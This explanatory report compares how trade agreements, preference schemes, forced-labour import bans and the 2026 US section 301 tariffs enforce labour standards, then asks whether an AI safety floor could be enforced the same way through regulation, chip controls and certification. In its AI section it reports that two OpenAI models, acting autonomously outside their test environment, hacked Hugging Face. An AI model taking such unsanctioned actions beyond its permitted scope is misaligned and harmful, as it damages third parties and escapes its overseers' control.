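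Even if the United States had won its labour case against Guatemala, the ruling might have achieved little. The Dominican Republic-Central America Free Trade Agreement (CAFTA-DR) capped the fine at $15 million a year, adjusted for inflation, and the money would normally have gone into a fund for improving labour enforcement in Guatemala.

### South Korea and its ILO commitments

The European Union brought its first labour complaint under a trade agreement against South Korea, a rich country. In the agreement, which the two sides began to apply in 2011, South Korea had promised to respect the ILO's fundamental principles and to make "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify the fundamental conventions. Seven years later it had not ratified four of the eight conventions, including both on union rights. The EU's advisory group of unions, employers and campaigners had asked for action in 2014,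 but the EU did not request formal talks until December 2018.

The EU–Korea agreement also required both parties to enforce their domestic labour laws, but it included the same phrase about affecting trade over which the United States had lost its case. The EU relied on the article about ILO principles instead. Korea replied that a trade agreement could cover only labour issues related to trade.

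In January 2021 a panel of three experts ruled that Korea's ILO commitments covered all its workers, because it could not sensibly respect freedom of association only in export industries. The panel did not follow the Guatemalan ruling because the agreement in that case was worded differently. It found that Korea broke its own agreement by excluding some self-employed, dismissed and unemployed people from union membership, and by refusing to recognise a union that admitted them. It found no breach on ratification, because Korea had promised only to try to ratify the ILO conventions and had been trying, though slowly.

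Korea changed its laws even though the agreement provided no fine or tariff for this breach. In December 2020, shortly before the ruling, its parliament let dismissed workers join company unions, and in April 2021 the government ratified three of the four missing conventions. It did not ratify the fourth, No. 105, which bans forced labour as a political punishment and conflicts with Korean security law. A law passed in August 2025 removed the rule denying recognition to unions with members who did not count as workers.

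It is hard to say how much of this the EU caused. President Moon Jae-in had promised in his 2017 campaign to ratify the conventions, and Korean unions had pushed for ratification for years. Employers and the opposition were resisting, so the complaint probably helped a government that already shared its aim.

### Mexico and the rapid response mechanism

After the Guatemala case, American unions and their allies in Congress wanted labour clauses that were easier to enforce. The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in 2020, reverses the burden of proof in ordinary labour disputes between governments. A panel must presume that a government's failure to meet its labour obligations affects trade unless that government shows otherwise.

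The agreement also created the rapid response mechanism, which lets one government act against a single factory, mine or call centre in another country. Bown and Claussen (2024), in *The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement*, trace it to the long-running problem of Mexican workers' rights in North American trade. For most of a century, unions loyal to the state or to employers had signed contracts that many of their members never saw.

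A case against a Mexican factory goes through these stages, according to Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026):

1. Anyone may petition a US government committee, which has 30 days to decide whether there is credible evidence that the factory is denying workers the right to organise or bargain.
2. If there is, the United States asks Mexico to investigate. Mexico has 45 days to do so.
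3. If Mexico confirms a violation, the two governments have ten days to consult on a remedy.
4. If they disagree, the United States may ask for a panel of labour experts.
5. If the panel finds a violation, the United States may withdraw tariff benefits from the factory's goods or impose penalties on them. It may block imports from repeat offenders.

The pressure begins long before any panel meets. When the United States asks for an investigation, it normally also suspends the final settlement of customs duties on the factory's goods. Importers then don't know what they will owe and may start looking for another supplier.

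Nobody has to prove that the violation affected trade. The workplace only has to be in a covered sector, which excludes farms, and either trade across the border or compete with firms that do.

The United States had used the mechanism in about 40 cases by August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026). Mexico's labour ministry counts more, apparently because it includes requests from Canada, which has a separate mechanism with Mexico. On 12 November the ministry reported 52 cases, of which 33 were closed, according to La Capital's *STPS defiende avances del T-MEC y rechaza interpretación de casos* (2026). It had finished 49 investigations and found no violation in 14 of them. A week later the United States opened another case, against Polygroup Industrias. El Economista's *Patrones y sindicatos urgen una revisión trilateral para el Mecanismo Laboral* (2026)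 quotes an employers' lawyer who put the count at 54 by 2 December, covering some 70,000 workers.

Typical remedies are modest and specific. In four cases with completed remediation plans, companies had to promise to stay neutral between unions, train their managers, install anonymous complaint boxes and pay lost wages or severance (El Economista's *Concluye plan de reparación en 4 de 52 casos del T-MEC* (2026)). One company, the food company Alimentos Grole, also reinstated nine dismissed workers with back pay and disbanded a committee that management had promoted as a rival to the union.

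The best-known success came early, at a General Motors plant in Silao with 6,500 employees. Workers there used the mechanism to get an honest vote on their contract, then formed an independent union and negotiated a pay rise of 8.5 per cent. VU Manufacturas was the subject of two cases, but the company was already close to bankruptcy and shut the factory.

Brookings reports that by August 2025, workers had gained a new union or a new or revised contract in 11 of 32 concluded cases. The US government estimated that 42,000 workers had benefited in some way by January 2025. That is fewer than one in a hundred of Mexico's manufacturing workers, although managers elsewhere may have behaved better to avoid a case. The mechanism has not narrowed the wage gap between Mexico and the United States or brought back American factory jobs, which some of its supporters had hoped it would do.

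It has also slowed. The figures below come from El Economista's *Mecanismo Laboral del T-MEC triplica sus tiempos y acumula récord histórico* (2026), which counted 48 cases by September 2026.

| Year filed | Cases | Days to close |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 | 62 and 133 |
| 2022 | 3 | 6 to 87 |
| 2023 | 13 | 35 to 371 |
| 2024 | 11 | Up to 580, with some still open |
| 2025 | 14 | Up to 353, with some still open |

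Panels account for part of the delay. ICPA's *Labor* (2026), a tracker for trade-compliance professionals, reports that by October 2026 two panels had found violations, one at the call-centre company Atento and one at the Camino Rojo mine, and a third had decided it lacked jurisdiction over the San Martín mine.

### A mechanism that points south

Every case so far has concerned a workplace in Mexico. Mexico can also act against American workplaces, but only where the US labour board has already issued an order against the employer and that order is being enforced. The United States faces no such limit. Members of Congress called these conditions "important safeguards" in 2019. Developing countries had feared that a WTO clause would fall mainly on them even if it applied equally to everyone. These rules are unequal as written, and Mexico accepted them to keep its access to the American market.

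Mexican employers complain that they cannot always see the accusation against them, and that investigators treat a video or screenshot without context as solid proof. At a December 2026 meeting hosted by the Confederation of Mexican Workers, they and several union leaders called on the three governments to review the mechanism. The confederation is an old union federation that stands to lose members. In one recent case, Mexican investigators found that managers had helped one of its affiliates against an independent union.

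Unions that compete with the old federations want a stronger mechanism. In a statement titled *Canadian and Mexican unions call for improved labour rights protections* (Trade Justice Network, 2026), Canadian and Mexican unions criticised flawed investigations and slow panels. They asked for the mechanism to cover all the ILO's core standards and apply fully to the United States and Canada.

The mechanism did not change in the agreement's first joint review. On 1 July 2026 the United States refused to extend the USMCA in its current form for another sixteen years, although Canada and Mexico were willing. The agreement remains in force until 2036, and the three countries will review it every year until they renew it or it expires. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told the Senate that labour would probably need more work in 2027. His office is taking public comments for the next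 review until 12 January.

The Trump administration keeps filing cases. Vanguardia's *Aumentan peticiones sindicales a EU por abusos laborales* (2026) counted 20 between January 2025 and late October 2026. But the administration has also ended many of the technical projects meant to help Mexico enforce its own labour law. Congress had set aside $180 million over four years for those projects.

### Improving before the signature

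A country has most leverage over a trading partner's labour standards before it signs an agreement, when it can still walk away. Afterwards it has to prove a breach. In a 2012 statistical study of US trade agreements, the political scientist Moonhawk Kim found that countries improved their protection of workers in the years before they signed, as they tried to make themselves acceptable to the United States.

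Mexico and Vietnam both reformed their labour laws before their trade agreements took effect. Unions had complained to the ILO in 2009 about sham contracts in Mexico, and the Obama administration pressed for reform during talks on a Pacific trade agreement. Mexico changed its constitution in 2017, and in 2019, before the USMCA took effect, it required secret votes on union contracts and set up new labour courts. Vietnam adopted a new labour code in 2019 and ratified the ILO conventions on collective bargaining and on the abolition of forced labour while its agreement with the EU was awaiting approval. It has not ratified Convention No. 87, on freedom of association, and Corley-Coulibaly and colleagues note that putting the reforms into practice has been difficult.

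Some countries might have reformed anyway, and the United States may have chosen partners that were already improving. Sabina Dewan and Lucas Ronconi tried to account for this in a 2018 study of Latin America by comparing changes in countries that signed agreements with the United States to changes over the same period in countries that did not. Signing was followed by about 20 per cent more labour inspectors and almost 60 per cent more inspections. That is a real change in what governments do, though more inspections do not guarantee better conditions in factories.

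Researchers disagree about promotional clauses. Evgeny Postnikov and Ida Bastiaens found in 2014 that labour rights improved after EU agreements took effect, and credited the dialogue the agreements set up. Researchers who looked closely at this dialogue are less positive. Those who followed it in Moldova found that it did not deal effectively with the country's labour problems, and those who studied the advisory groups found that members exchanged information but had little influence on policy. The EU's group for Vietnam complained that the first joint meeting had to be cancelled because Vietnam had not set up its own group.

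### What separated the stronger cases

| | Cambodia | Guatemala | South Korea | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Larger export quota | Capped fine | None beyond the ruling | Loss of one workplace's trade benefits |
| Who investigated | ILO monitors | US government, then a panel | EU, then a panel | Mexican ministry, sometimes then a panel |
| Who had to change | Factories | Government | Government | One workplace |
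| Proof of an effect on trade | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Time taken | Yearly decisions | Nine years | Two years | 6 to 580 days, for closed cases |

The clearest weakness of the labour clauses was the need to prove that violations affected trade. The panel in the Guatemala case found dozens of violations but had to rule for the government because that effect had not been proved. Speed matters most for union rights, because a dismissed organiser who wins after nine years has usually found other work, and the union no longer exists.

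A penalty is easier to defend when it targets a single workplace. A tariff on all Mexican car parts would punish factories that obey the law, along with their workers. The rapid response mechanism avoids this, and it gives Mexico's government less reason to protect the offender. It would be much less useful against a state like Belarus, where the government itself jails union leaders.

Of the four, only Cambodia had outsiders without a commercial interest check conditions inside factories. Mexico and the United States often argue about the facts instead. At the tyre maker Corporación de Occidente, Mexico found no denial of rights, but the two governments still agreed on a plan that offered twelve dismissed workers their jobs back or severance pay. In late November 2026 Mexico cleared a textile factory that the United States had accused six weeks earlier.

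Cambodia also shows that a reward can achieve a lot but easily disappear. The United States could offer extra quota only because it was restricting everyone's clothing exports, and it gave up that power in 2005. Similarly, a government that has already cut its tariffs has little left to offer in return for better labour standards.

South Korea had almost none of these advantages. It faced no penalty, received no reward and waited two years for a ruling, yet it changed its law more thoroughly than Guatemala did under threat of a fine. Its president wanted the reform, as did the Mexican governments that rewrote their labour law. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of a well-designed clause from that of a government willing to use it.

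## What happens when one country ties trade to labour standards on its own?

A large importing country can act against labour abuses abroad without winning a vote at the WTO or negotiating a labour clause. It can withdraw a tariff concession, ban certain goods at its border or impose a new tariff. The exporting country has no say in the standard, and the importing government usually decides who has met it.

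### Withdrawing tariff preferences

Under the Generalized System of Preferences, the United States and the European Union have both let developing countries export many goods to them at reduced tariffs without asking for tariff cuts in return. Zandvliet notes that both schemes attach labour conditions. If a country loses its preferences, its exports face the ordinary tariff again. Rich countries have no preferences to lose, so this penalty can only fall on poorer ones.

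The threat has sometimes worked. The economists Kimberly Ann Elliott and Richard Freeman judged in 2003 that American reviews of trade preferences had contributed to better treatment of workers in about half of the cases. But some countries had little to lose. In June 2013, two months after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, President Obama suspended the country's preferences. This affected less than 1 per cent of Bangladesh's exports to the United States, because the American scheme did not cover clothing. The EU let in Bangladeshi clothes duty-free, so it could have done far more damage by suspending its preferences, but it kept them and agreed a plan for safer factories with Bangladesh and the ILO.

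In August 2020 the EU withdrew preferences on about a fifth of its imports from Cambodia, over political repression as well as restrictions on unions. Cambodia's courts had dissolved the main opposition party three years earlier, and the government did not let it return. Like Belarus, Cambodia accepted the loss of preferences. The American scheme expired at the end of 2020, so the US no longer had preferences it could threaten to withdraw.

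### Bans on goods made with forced labour

An importing country can aim a ban more narrowly, at the goods of a single factory. The United States has banned imports made with forced labour since the Tariff Act of 1930. The main motive then was to protect American industry from low-wage or unpaid competition, according to *The USTR Section 301 Forced Labor Investigation* in the newsletter Rules of the Chain. The law's wording supports this, because until 2016 it exempted goods that American producers could not supply in sufficient quantity, so it applied mainly where an American producer stood to gain.

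US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can issue an order to detain a producer's goods once it has evidence that reasonably indicates forced labour. The importer may send the goods elsewhere or try to show that they were made without forced labour. CBP can lift the order when it decides that the producer has corrected the problem.

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 reverses the burden of proof for goods from Xinjiang, the region of western China where the United States accuses the authorities of forcing Uyghurs and other minorities to work. China denies the accusation. US customs officers must presume that goods involve forced labour if they were made even partly in Xinjiang or by a company on a government list, unless the importer provides clear and convincing evidence otherwise. *Make the Forced Labor 301 Tariffs a Win for Workers* (Castro, 2026) reports that the list did not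 change between January 2025 and 31 July 2026, when the government added 43 companies. Charita Libao Castro led work on forced labour at the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) before retiring in 2026.

The EU adopted its own Forced Labour Regulation in 2024 and will enforce it from December 2027. The regulation contains no presumption against any region, so authorities will have to establish forced labour case by case. Because it also covers goods made inside the EU, it is harder to call protectionist than the American ban, which covers only imports.

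Some companies have repaid their workers' recruitment fees because of the American ban. Migrant workers often borrow to pay these fees and then cannot afford to leave. In 2020, CBP blocked rubber gloves from Top Glove, a Malaysian manufacturer. Two weeks later the company began promising to repay fees, as much as $12.65 million to 10,000 workers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *How s307 of the US Tariff Act can be leveraged*.

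*A Global Forced Labor Import Regime Is Emerging*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes similar repayments by a Taiwanese bicycle maker. It also cites CBP's own totals of $85 million recovered for workers and 16 companies released from bans since 2018 because the agency judged that they had dealt with their violations. Outsiders have not verified all of these judgements, and workers' organisations dispute at least one. Laura Murphy, who wrote the analysis, supports import bans and has drafted a model for them, but she concedes that the evidence so far is limited.

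A ban does much less for workers when the state forces them to work. Murphy does not expect a ban to change conditions for people in Xinjiang, North Korea or Turkmenistan's cotton fields. But by August 2025, firms selling solar panels, clothes, flooring and cars had found other suppliers to comply with the Xinjiang law. The original suppliers could still look for customers in countries without a ban, which is the best argument for other countries to adopt one.

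Unlike a government that loses its trade preferences, a company can challenge an import ban in an American court. In September 2025 the US Court of International Trade threw out a forced labour finding by Customs and Border Protection (CBP) against Kingtom Aluminio, a Dominican aluminium company. CBP had published conclusions without citing specific evidence, according to Crowell & Moring's *CIT Vacates CBP Forced Labor Finding Against Aluminum Importer* (2025). Castro blames politics for the US government's decision to lift another ban, on sugar from the Dominican company Central Romana.

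### The child workers of Bangladesh

The best-known case of a trade threat harming workers involves a bill that never became law. In 1992 US senator Tom Harkin proposed banning imports made by children. Bangladeshi garment manufacturers expected Congress to pass the bill, and Castro writes that they dismissed tens of thousands of child workers in the autumn of 1993. They were also under pressure from an American television report that had shown children in Bangladesh sewing clothes for Walmart.

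UNICEF, the UN children's agency, put the number of dismissals at about 50,000 in *The State of the World's Children 1997*. UNICEF staff, the ILO and local organisations later visited some of the children and found them breaking stones, hustling on the streets and working in prostitution, all of which UNICEF considered more dangerous than garment work. Some mothers had given up their own factory jobs to look after children who had been dismissed.

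These visits established that some children ended up in worse work, but not how many, because the visitors did not follow a representative sample. Even the figure of 50,000 was an estimate. Later writers were often more confident. Paul Krugman wrote in the *New York Times* in 2001, citing the charity Oxfam, that a significant number of the children had been forced into prostitution. That may be true, but the visits alone don't establish it, and they don't establish how many children went to school, stayed at home or moved to small workshops that did not export.

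In July 1995, the manufacturers' association, UNICEF and the ILO took a different approach, agreeing that factories would dismiss no more children until school places were ready. Each child who enrolled received about $7 a month to replace part of the lost wage. A survey found roughly 10,000 children still in the factories, and several thousand went on to the schools. The agreement came almost two years after the mass dismissals, too late for most of the children who had lost their jobs. The case is strong evidence against a sudden threat with no provision for the workers, but weaker evidence against restricting child labour at all.

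### The American tariffs of 2026

Harkin's bill would have banned imports of goods made by children. In 2026 the United States acted much more broadly, putting a tariff on goods from 60 economies regardless of who had made them.

The tariffs followed a Supreme Court ruling on 20 February 2026 that an emergency-powers law did not authorise President Trump's earlier tariffs on most of the world. He replaced those with a 10 per cent global tariff under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which limits such tariffs to 150 days. On 7 May the Court of International Trade also ruled against that tariff, and the government appealed, according to Skadden's *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs* (2026).

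By then USTR had also opened 60 investigations, on 12 March, under section 301 of the same act. Section 301 lets the United States retaliate against foreign practices that are unreasonable and burden American commerce. On 2 June USTR found all 60 economies at fault and proposed extra tariffs of 10 or 12.5 per cent. *US faces broad opposition to proposed tariffs on 60 economies* (Chi, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, puts 16 economies at the lower rate and 44 at the higher. *USTR Announces Proposed Tariff Rates Under Section 301 Forced Labor Investigation* (Kagan, 2026) puts 14 at the lower rate, which would leave 46 at the higher.

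After more hearings and over 1,600 written comments, the new tariffs began at one minute past midnight on 24 July, just as the section 122 tariff expired. USTR (2026) set these final rates:

| Economies | Extra tariff |
|---|---|
| 17 that had at least a partial ban on forced-labour imports, or had promised one in a trade deal with the United States, including Bangladesh, Canada, India, Mexico and the United Kingdom | 10% |
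| The European Union, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan | 10% or 12.5%, with the ordinary tariff counted towards it on certain products |
| The other 38, including China and Brazil | 12.5% |

Many goods are exempt from the tariffs. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Forced Labor, Meet Section 301* (2026), these include Canadian and Mexican goods that enter duty-free under the USMCA, and textiles and clothing covered by the Central American agreement. USTR also exempted products that the United States cannot produce in sufficient quantity or at a reasonable price. Castro notes that this closely resembles the old exemption in the 1930 ban. Murphy found coffee, paprika and many critical minerals on the exempt list, although producers are known to use forced labour for all of them.

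### A test of import laws

USTR assessed whether each economy banned imports made with forced labour and enforced the ban, not how much forced labour there was in the economy itself. It found that 54 of the 60 had no effective ban and six had a ban but failed to enforce it. A country with no forced labour could therefore face the higher rate for not keeping out goods made with forced labour elsewhere.

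The United States treated forced labour in Jordan separately from Jordan's policy on importing goods made with forced labour. In June 2026 US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) issued an order against clothing made in Jordan because it had evidence of forced labour there. In July the United States cut its proposed tariff on Jordanian goods from 12.5 to 10 per cent because Jordan had promised to ban imports made with forced labour.

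USTR's reasoning for judging countries by their import laws has several steps:

1. A company that uses forced labour can undercut one that does not.
2. A country that admits the company's goods helps it to stay in business.
3. American producers then compete with those goods at home and abroad. They may also face more competition from honest foreign producers, who have lost customers in their own markets and turn to the United States instead.

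Each step is plausible, but the evidence about particular economies could be thin. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), USTR noted that Hong Kong had been one of the largest importers of Chinese cotton products between 2016 and 2019, and called competition from clothes made with forced labour "one factor" in the decline of American clothing production. Neither point shows how much an import ban in Hong Kong would have helped a clothing factory in North Carolina. In 2026 USTR both made the accusation and decided whether it was true, whereas in the Guatemala case an independent panel required the United States to prove a competitive advantage employer by employer.

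### The government's defence and its critics

Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, defended the tariffs by arguing that governments had relied on "moral suasion" for decades without ridding the world's supply chains of forced labour. The statute also supports his case, since it classes a persistent pattern of permitting forced labour as unreasonable. USTR says the United States is the only country that both bans such imports and enforces the ban effectively, and that the tariffs are meant to get others to do the same.

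Governments responded to the threat of tariffs in March. By 5 August, Castro reports, 25 governments and the EU had import bans in law or on the way. Cambodia, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Vietnam were among those that adopted one after the threat. No campaign by unions or human rights groups had ever produced results so quickly. But passing a law doesn't guarantee enforcement, and many governments that ratified ILO conventions did little afterwards. Murphy worries that the rush left no time to consult workers, and that governments may enforce the bans only against their adversaries or use them to hurt companies that compete with their friends.

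Trading partners rejected both the accusation and the planned tariffs. China's foreign ministry told reporters there was no forced labour in China, according to ABC News' *US says it plans extra tariffs of 10% or more* (2026). Officials in Australia, the EU and South Africa also objected to the tariffs. Several of the governments under investigation disputed that forced labour in their supply chains had burdened American commerce.

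American importers complained that the tariffs did not distinguish between good and bad suppliers. FDRA (2026), which represents footwear companies, argued that its members had spent heavily to remove forced labour from their supply chains and would now pay the same as everyone else. The law firm Benesch points out that goods made with forced labour were already illegal to import. So a tariff on lawful imports falls on goods that no one has shown to involve forced labour.

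Labour campaigners were divided. ATEST, an alliance of anti-slavery groups, welcomed the investigations as recognition that tolerating forced labour was an unfair trade practice. The Alliance for American Manufacturing, a group of manufacturers and the steelworkers' union, praised how quickly foreign governments had reacted. Others feared that tariffs would cost workers their jobs and leave them more exposed to traffickers. Castro wants to keep up the pressure but would make governments fund enforcement and require back pay for victims. She also notes that the AFL-CIO filed section 301 petitions over workers' rights in China in 2004 and 2006, and that USTR declined both.

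Wolters Kluwer's *The Intersection of Forced Labour and Tariffs*, a commentary by a former ILO lawyer, is harsher. It argues that the tariffs confirm suspicions that labour advocates spent decades trying to overcome, and it questions whether the United States was entitled to lead such a campaign. As Charnovitz pointed out in *Using Trade Strategies to Combat Forced Labor* (2022), the United States has not ratified the ILO's Forced Labour Convention of 1930. An official American panel found that private companies there profit from prison labour in ways the convention forbids.

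### The challenge in court

Small businesses sued on the day the tariffs began, arguing that Trump was reviving duties the Supreme Court had already struck down (South China Morning Post, *US small businesses sue Trump administration over new ‘forced labour’ tariffs*, 2026). One of them, the spice importer Burlap & Barrel, had already won its case against the section 122 tariff. Twenty-five Democratic-led states also sued.

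Three judges of the Court of International Trade, appointed by Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, heard the cases on 30 September. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. trade court probes Trump’s ‘forced labour’ tariffs* (2026) describes the arguments. Pratik Shah, for the small businesses, told the judges that USTR had skipped the country-by-country findings that section 301 requires. He said that for the tariffs of Trump's first term, USTR had written a separate report on each country and tailored the penalty to it. Eric Hamilton, for the government, replied that USTR had thoroughly examined forced labour in world trade and did not have to prove a burden on American commerce "with metaphysical certainty".

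The judges could cancel the tariffs or send the matter back to USTR to give better reasons. Observers expected a decision within weeks, but Thompson Hine's *Tariffs/Trade Policy* (2026), a law firm's running log of trade news, had listed none by 17 November. A ruling against the government would not necessarily settle whether forced labour was a pretext, because the judges could rule on the missing findings alone.

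### Were the tariffs protectionist?

The timing is the strongest evidence that forced labour was not the main reason for the tariffs. They took effect the minute an earlier tariff expired, and that tariff had replaced one the Supreme Court had struck down. The exemptions also suggest that forced labour was not the main reason, since the administration largely carried them over, according to Steptoe's *From IEEPA to Section 301*, from the earlier tariffs, which had nothing to do with forced labour. Castro, who was at USTR when it turned to section 301, writes that even outsiders could see that forced labour was not the real problem.

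The tariffs' breadth also makes the labour explanation less convincing. The 60 economies supply 99.4 per cent of American imports, and labour conditions in them vary widely, yet the rates differ by only 2.5 percentage points. A campaign against forced labour would more naturally have started with the products that involve it. Instead, the tariffs exempt goods that Americans cannot produce, so they fall mainly on goods that compete with American ones, as a protectionist would want.

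Revenue gives the government another reason to keep the tariffs. Unlike an import ban, a tariff raises money for as long as the goods keep arriving. On $1 million of dutiable goods, an importer pays $125,000 if the exporting country has done nothing about forced labour and $100,000 if it has passed a ban. The Treasury therefore keeps four-fifths of the money even when the country does what Washington asked. USTR's fact sheet does not mention revenue, so these figures show that the government has an incentive, but not that it acted on it.

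The tariffs therefore support the fear that a powerful importer would use labour standards as cover for other aims. They are a less useful guide to how a WTO social clause would have worked, because the United States needed no approval from abroad in 2026. Under the unions' 1996 plan, WTO members would have decided together on any penalty, after an ILO investigation.

A country can, at least in principle, earn a lower tariff rate. Honduras, India, Sri Lanka and Trinidad and Tobago moved from 12.5 to 10 per cent between June and July by adopting bans, according to *Will There Be Further Adjustments to the Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs* (2026). Trump's memorandum limits each tariff to ending the practice USTR objected to, which suggests that a country with a well-enforced ban should pay nothing. But section 301 sets out no process for such reductions, and NYU Stern's *Can Tariffs Actually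 Reduce Forced Labor?* notes that the government has published no benchmarks for earning one. Top Glove could get its gloves back into the United States by repaying its workers, but India's exporters still pay 10 per cent after India passed the law Washington wanted, and they don't know what would bring the rate to zero.

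## Could an AI safety floor be enforced better than labour standards?

The United States could impose its forced-labour tariffs alone because exporters everywhere need American customers. Governments enforcing an AI safety floor could also apply pressure through advanced chips, which frontier developers need and very few companies can make. These governments would have far fewer companies to monitor than a labour ministry does. But nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a powerful AI model is safe, and the countries with the most AI development to be inspected are the United States and China.

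### What binds developers now

No treaty yet obliges governments to make frontier developers test their models or report incidents. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a floor backed by penalties. It covers any company, wherever it is based, that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Companies whose models may pose "systemic risks" have extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. They must test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP).

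These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, examine a model and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also impose a fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined €1.2 billion, far more than the capped fine Guatemala faced in its labour case.

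The AI Office prefers to start with what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then it was under some pressure. In July OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models, acting autonomously outside their test environment, had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

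In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October, incidents at AI companies had become the first test of the EU's enforcement of its AI rules, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026).

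The EU has few people to do this work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which the think tank Pour Demain called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. President Trump opposes federal legislation and relies on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026, promising to monitor their models' abilities and alignment (whether a model does what its developers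 intend), hire outside auditors, and have a board committee review their progress. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

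In December, the companies agreed that each would form an internal safety team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company chooses its own auditor, and Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Few unions would be likely to trust an inspection of a clothing factory if the factory had chosen the inspector and set the deadline.

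Other countries' rules are hard to combine into a floor. China requires companies to label AI-generated content and to carry out safety assessments. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that reporting duties differ in whether they specify who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due and what happens if a company doesn't file it. Two governments could both claim to require incident reports when only one could punish a company for failing to file them.

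The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The conference is based in China, but researchers from Beijing and Cambridge led the work together.

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. His office said Britain would pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027. It is still a proposal and binds nobody.

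### Three designs for enforcing a floor

The most detailed design for enforcing a floor borrows from aviation. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, call it jurisdictional certification, because an international body would certify states and leave the companies to them. It would work like this:

1. States set up an International AI Organization, which writes minimum standards together with national regulators.
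2. Each state puts the standards into its own law. It might license AI companies, large training runs, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation checks whether the state has the right laws and can enforce them, and then grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Certified states ban imports of AI products from uncertified states, along with other goods that have such AI in their supply chains. They can also refuse to export advanced chips to those states.
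5. In a stricter version, a state must impose these restrictions to keep its own certificate.

The fifth step addresses a problem the ILO never solved. When the ILO asked its members to review their dealings with Myanmar, governments that did nothing faced no penalty. Under the fifth step, a government that kept trading with an uncertified state could lose access to everyone else's markets. Trager and colleagues admit that this could also work in reverse, because the departure of a key market might set off a cascade of departures. If the United States left, for example, the other members would have to give up either American AI or their certificates, and many would probably keep the AI.

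The UN's civil aviation agency audits how well each state oversees its airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes its own assessment and can bar a country's airlines if the country falls short. A similar ban on AI models would be harder to enforce because models can be downloaded, while aircraft have to land somewhere. A ban on goods that uncertified AI helped to make would be harder still to enforce, since customs officers cannot tell by inspecting a product, such as a tyre, which model helped to design it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products and say export controls would have to evolve.

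Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposed a second design in 2025 that relies more on chips. An International AI Agency would monitor and certify national rules for frontier developers. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, states without a certified system could not import advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as a non-proliferation treaty for chips and links it to a verification body that could inspect in all member states. The penalty would work slowly, because an offending country would keep the chips it already had but fall behind as other countries bought newer ones.

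Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a third design in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). It would apply only to developers whose training runs exceeded a set amount of computing power, a rough measure of risk. These developers would need audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could halt development if the risk was unacceptable.

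| | State certification | Agency and chip agreement | Risk-threshold treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | National regulators inspect companies, and the organisation audits the regulators | National regulators, with an international agency checking them | Auditors, under a network of safety institutes |
| Who decides | The organisation, then each state through its import and export laws | The agency, then the states that export chips | The safety institutes |
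| What a violator loses | Sales of AI and goods made with it, and possibly chips | New advanced chips | Permission to continue development |

A threshold treaty might be the easiest to sign, because most countries have no developer near the threshold. But the threshold would need frequent revision. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched in three years by one that took about 1.25 × 10^25. A treaty that kept its threshold at 10^26 would by then miss models as dangerous as those it covers today. The treaty would need a further penalty for a government that let its developer ignore an order to stop.

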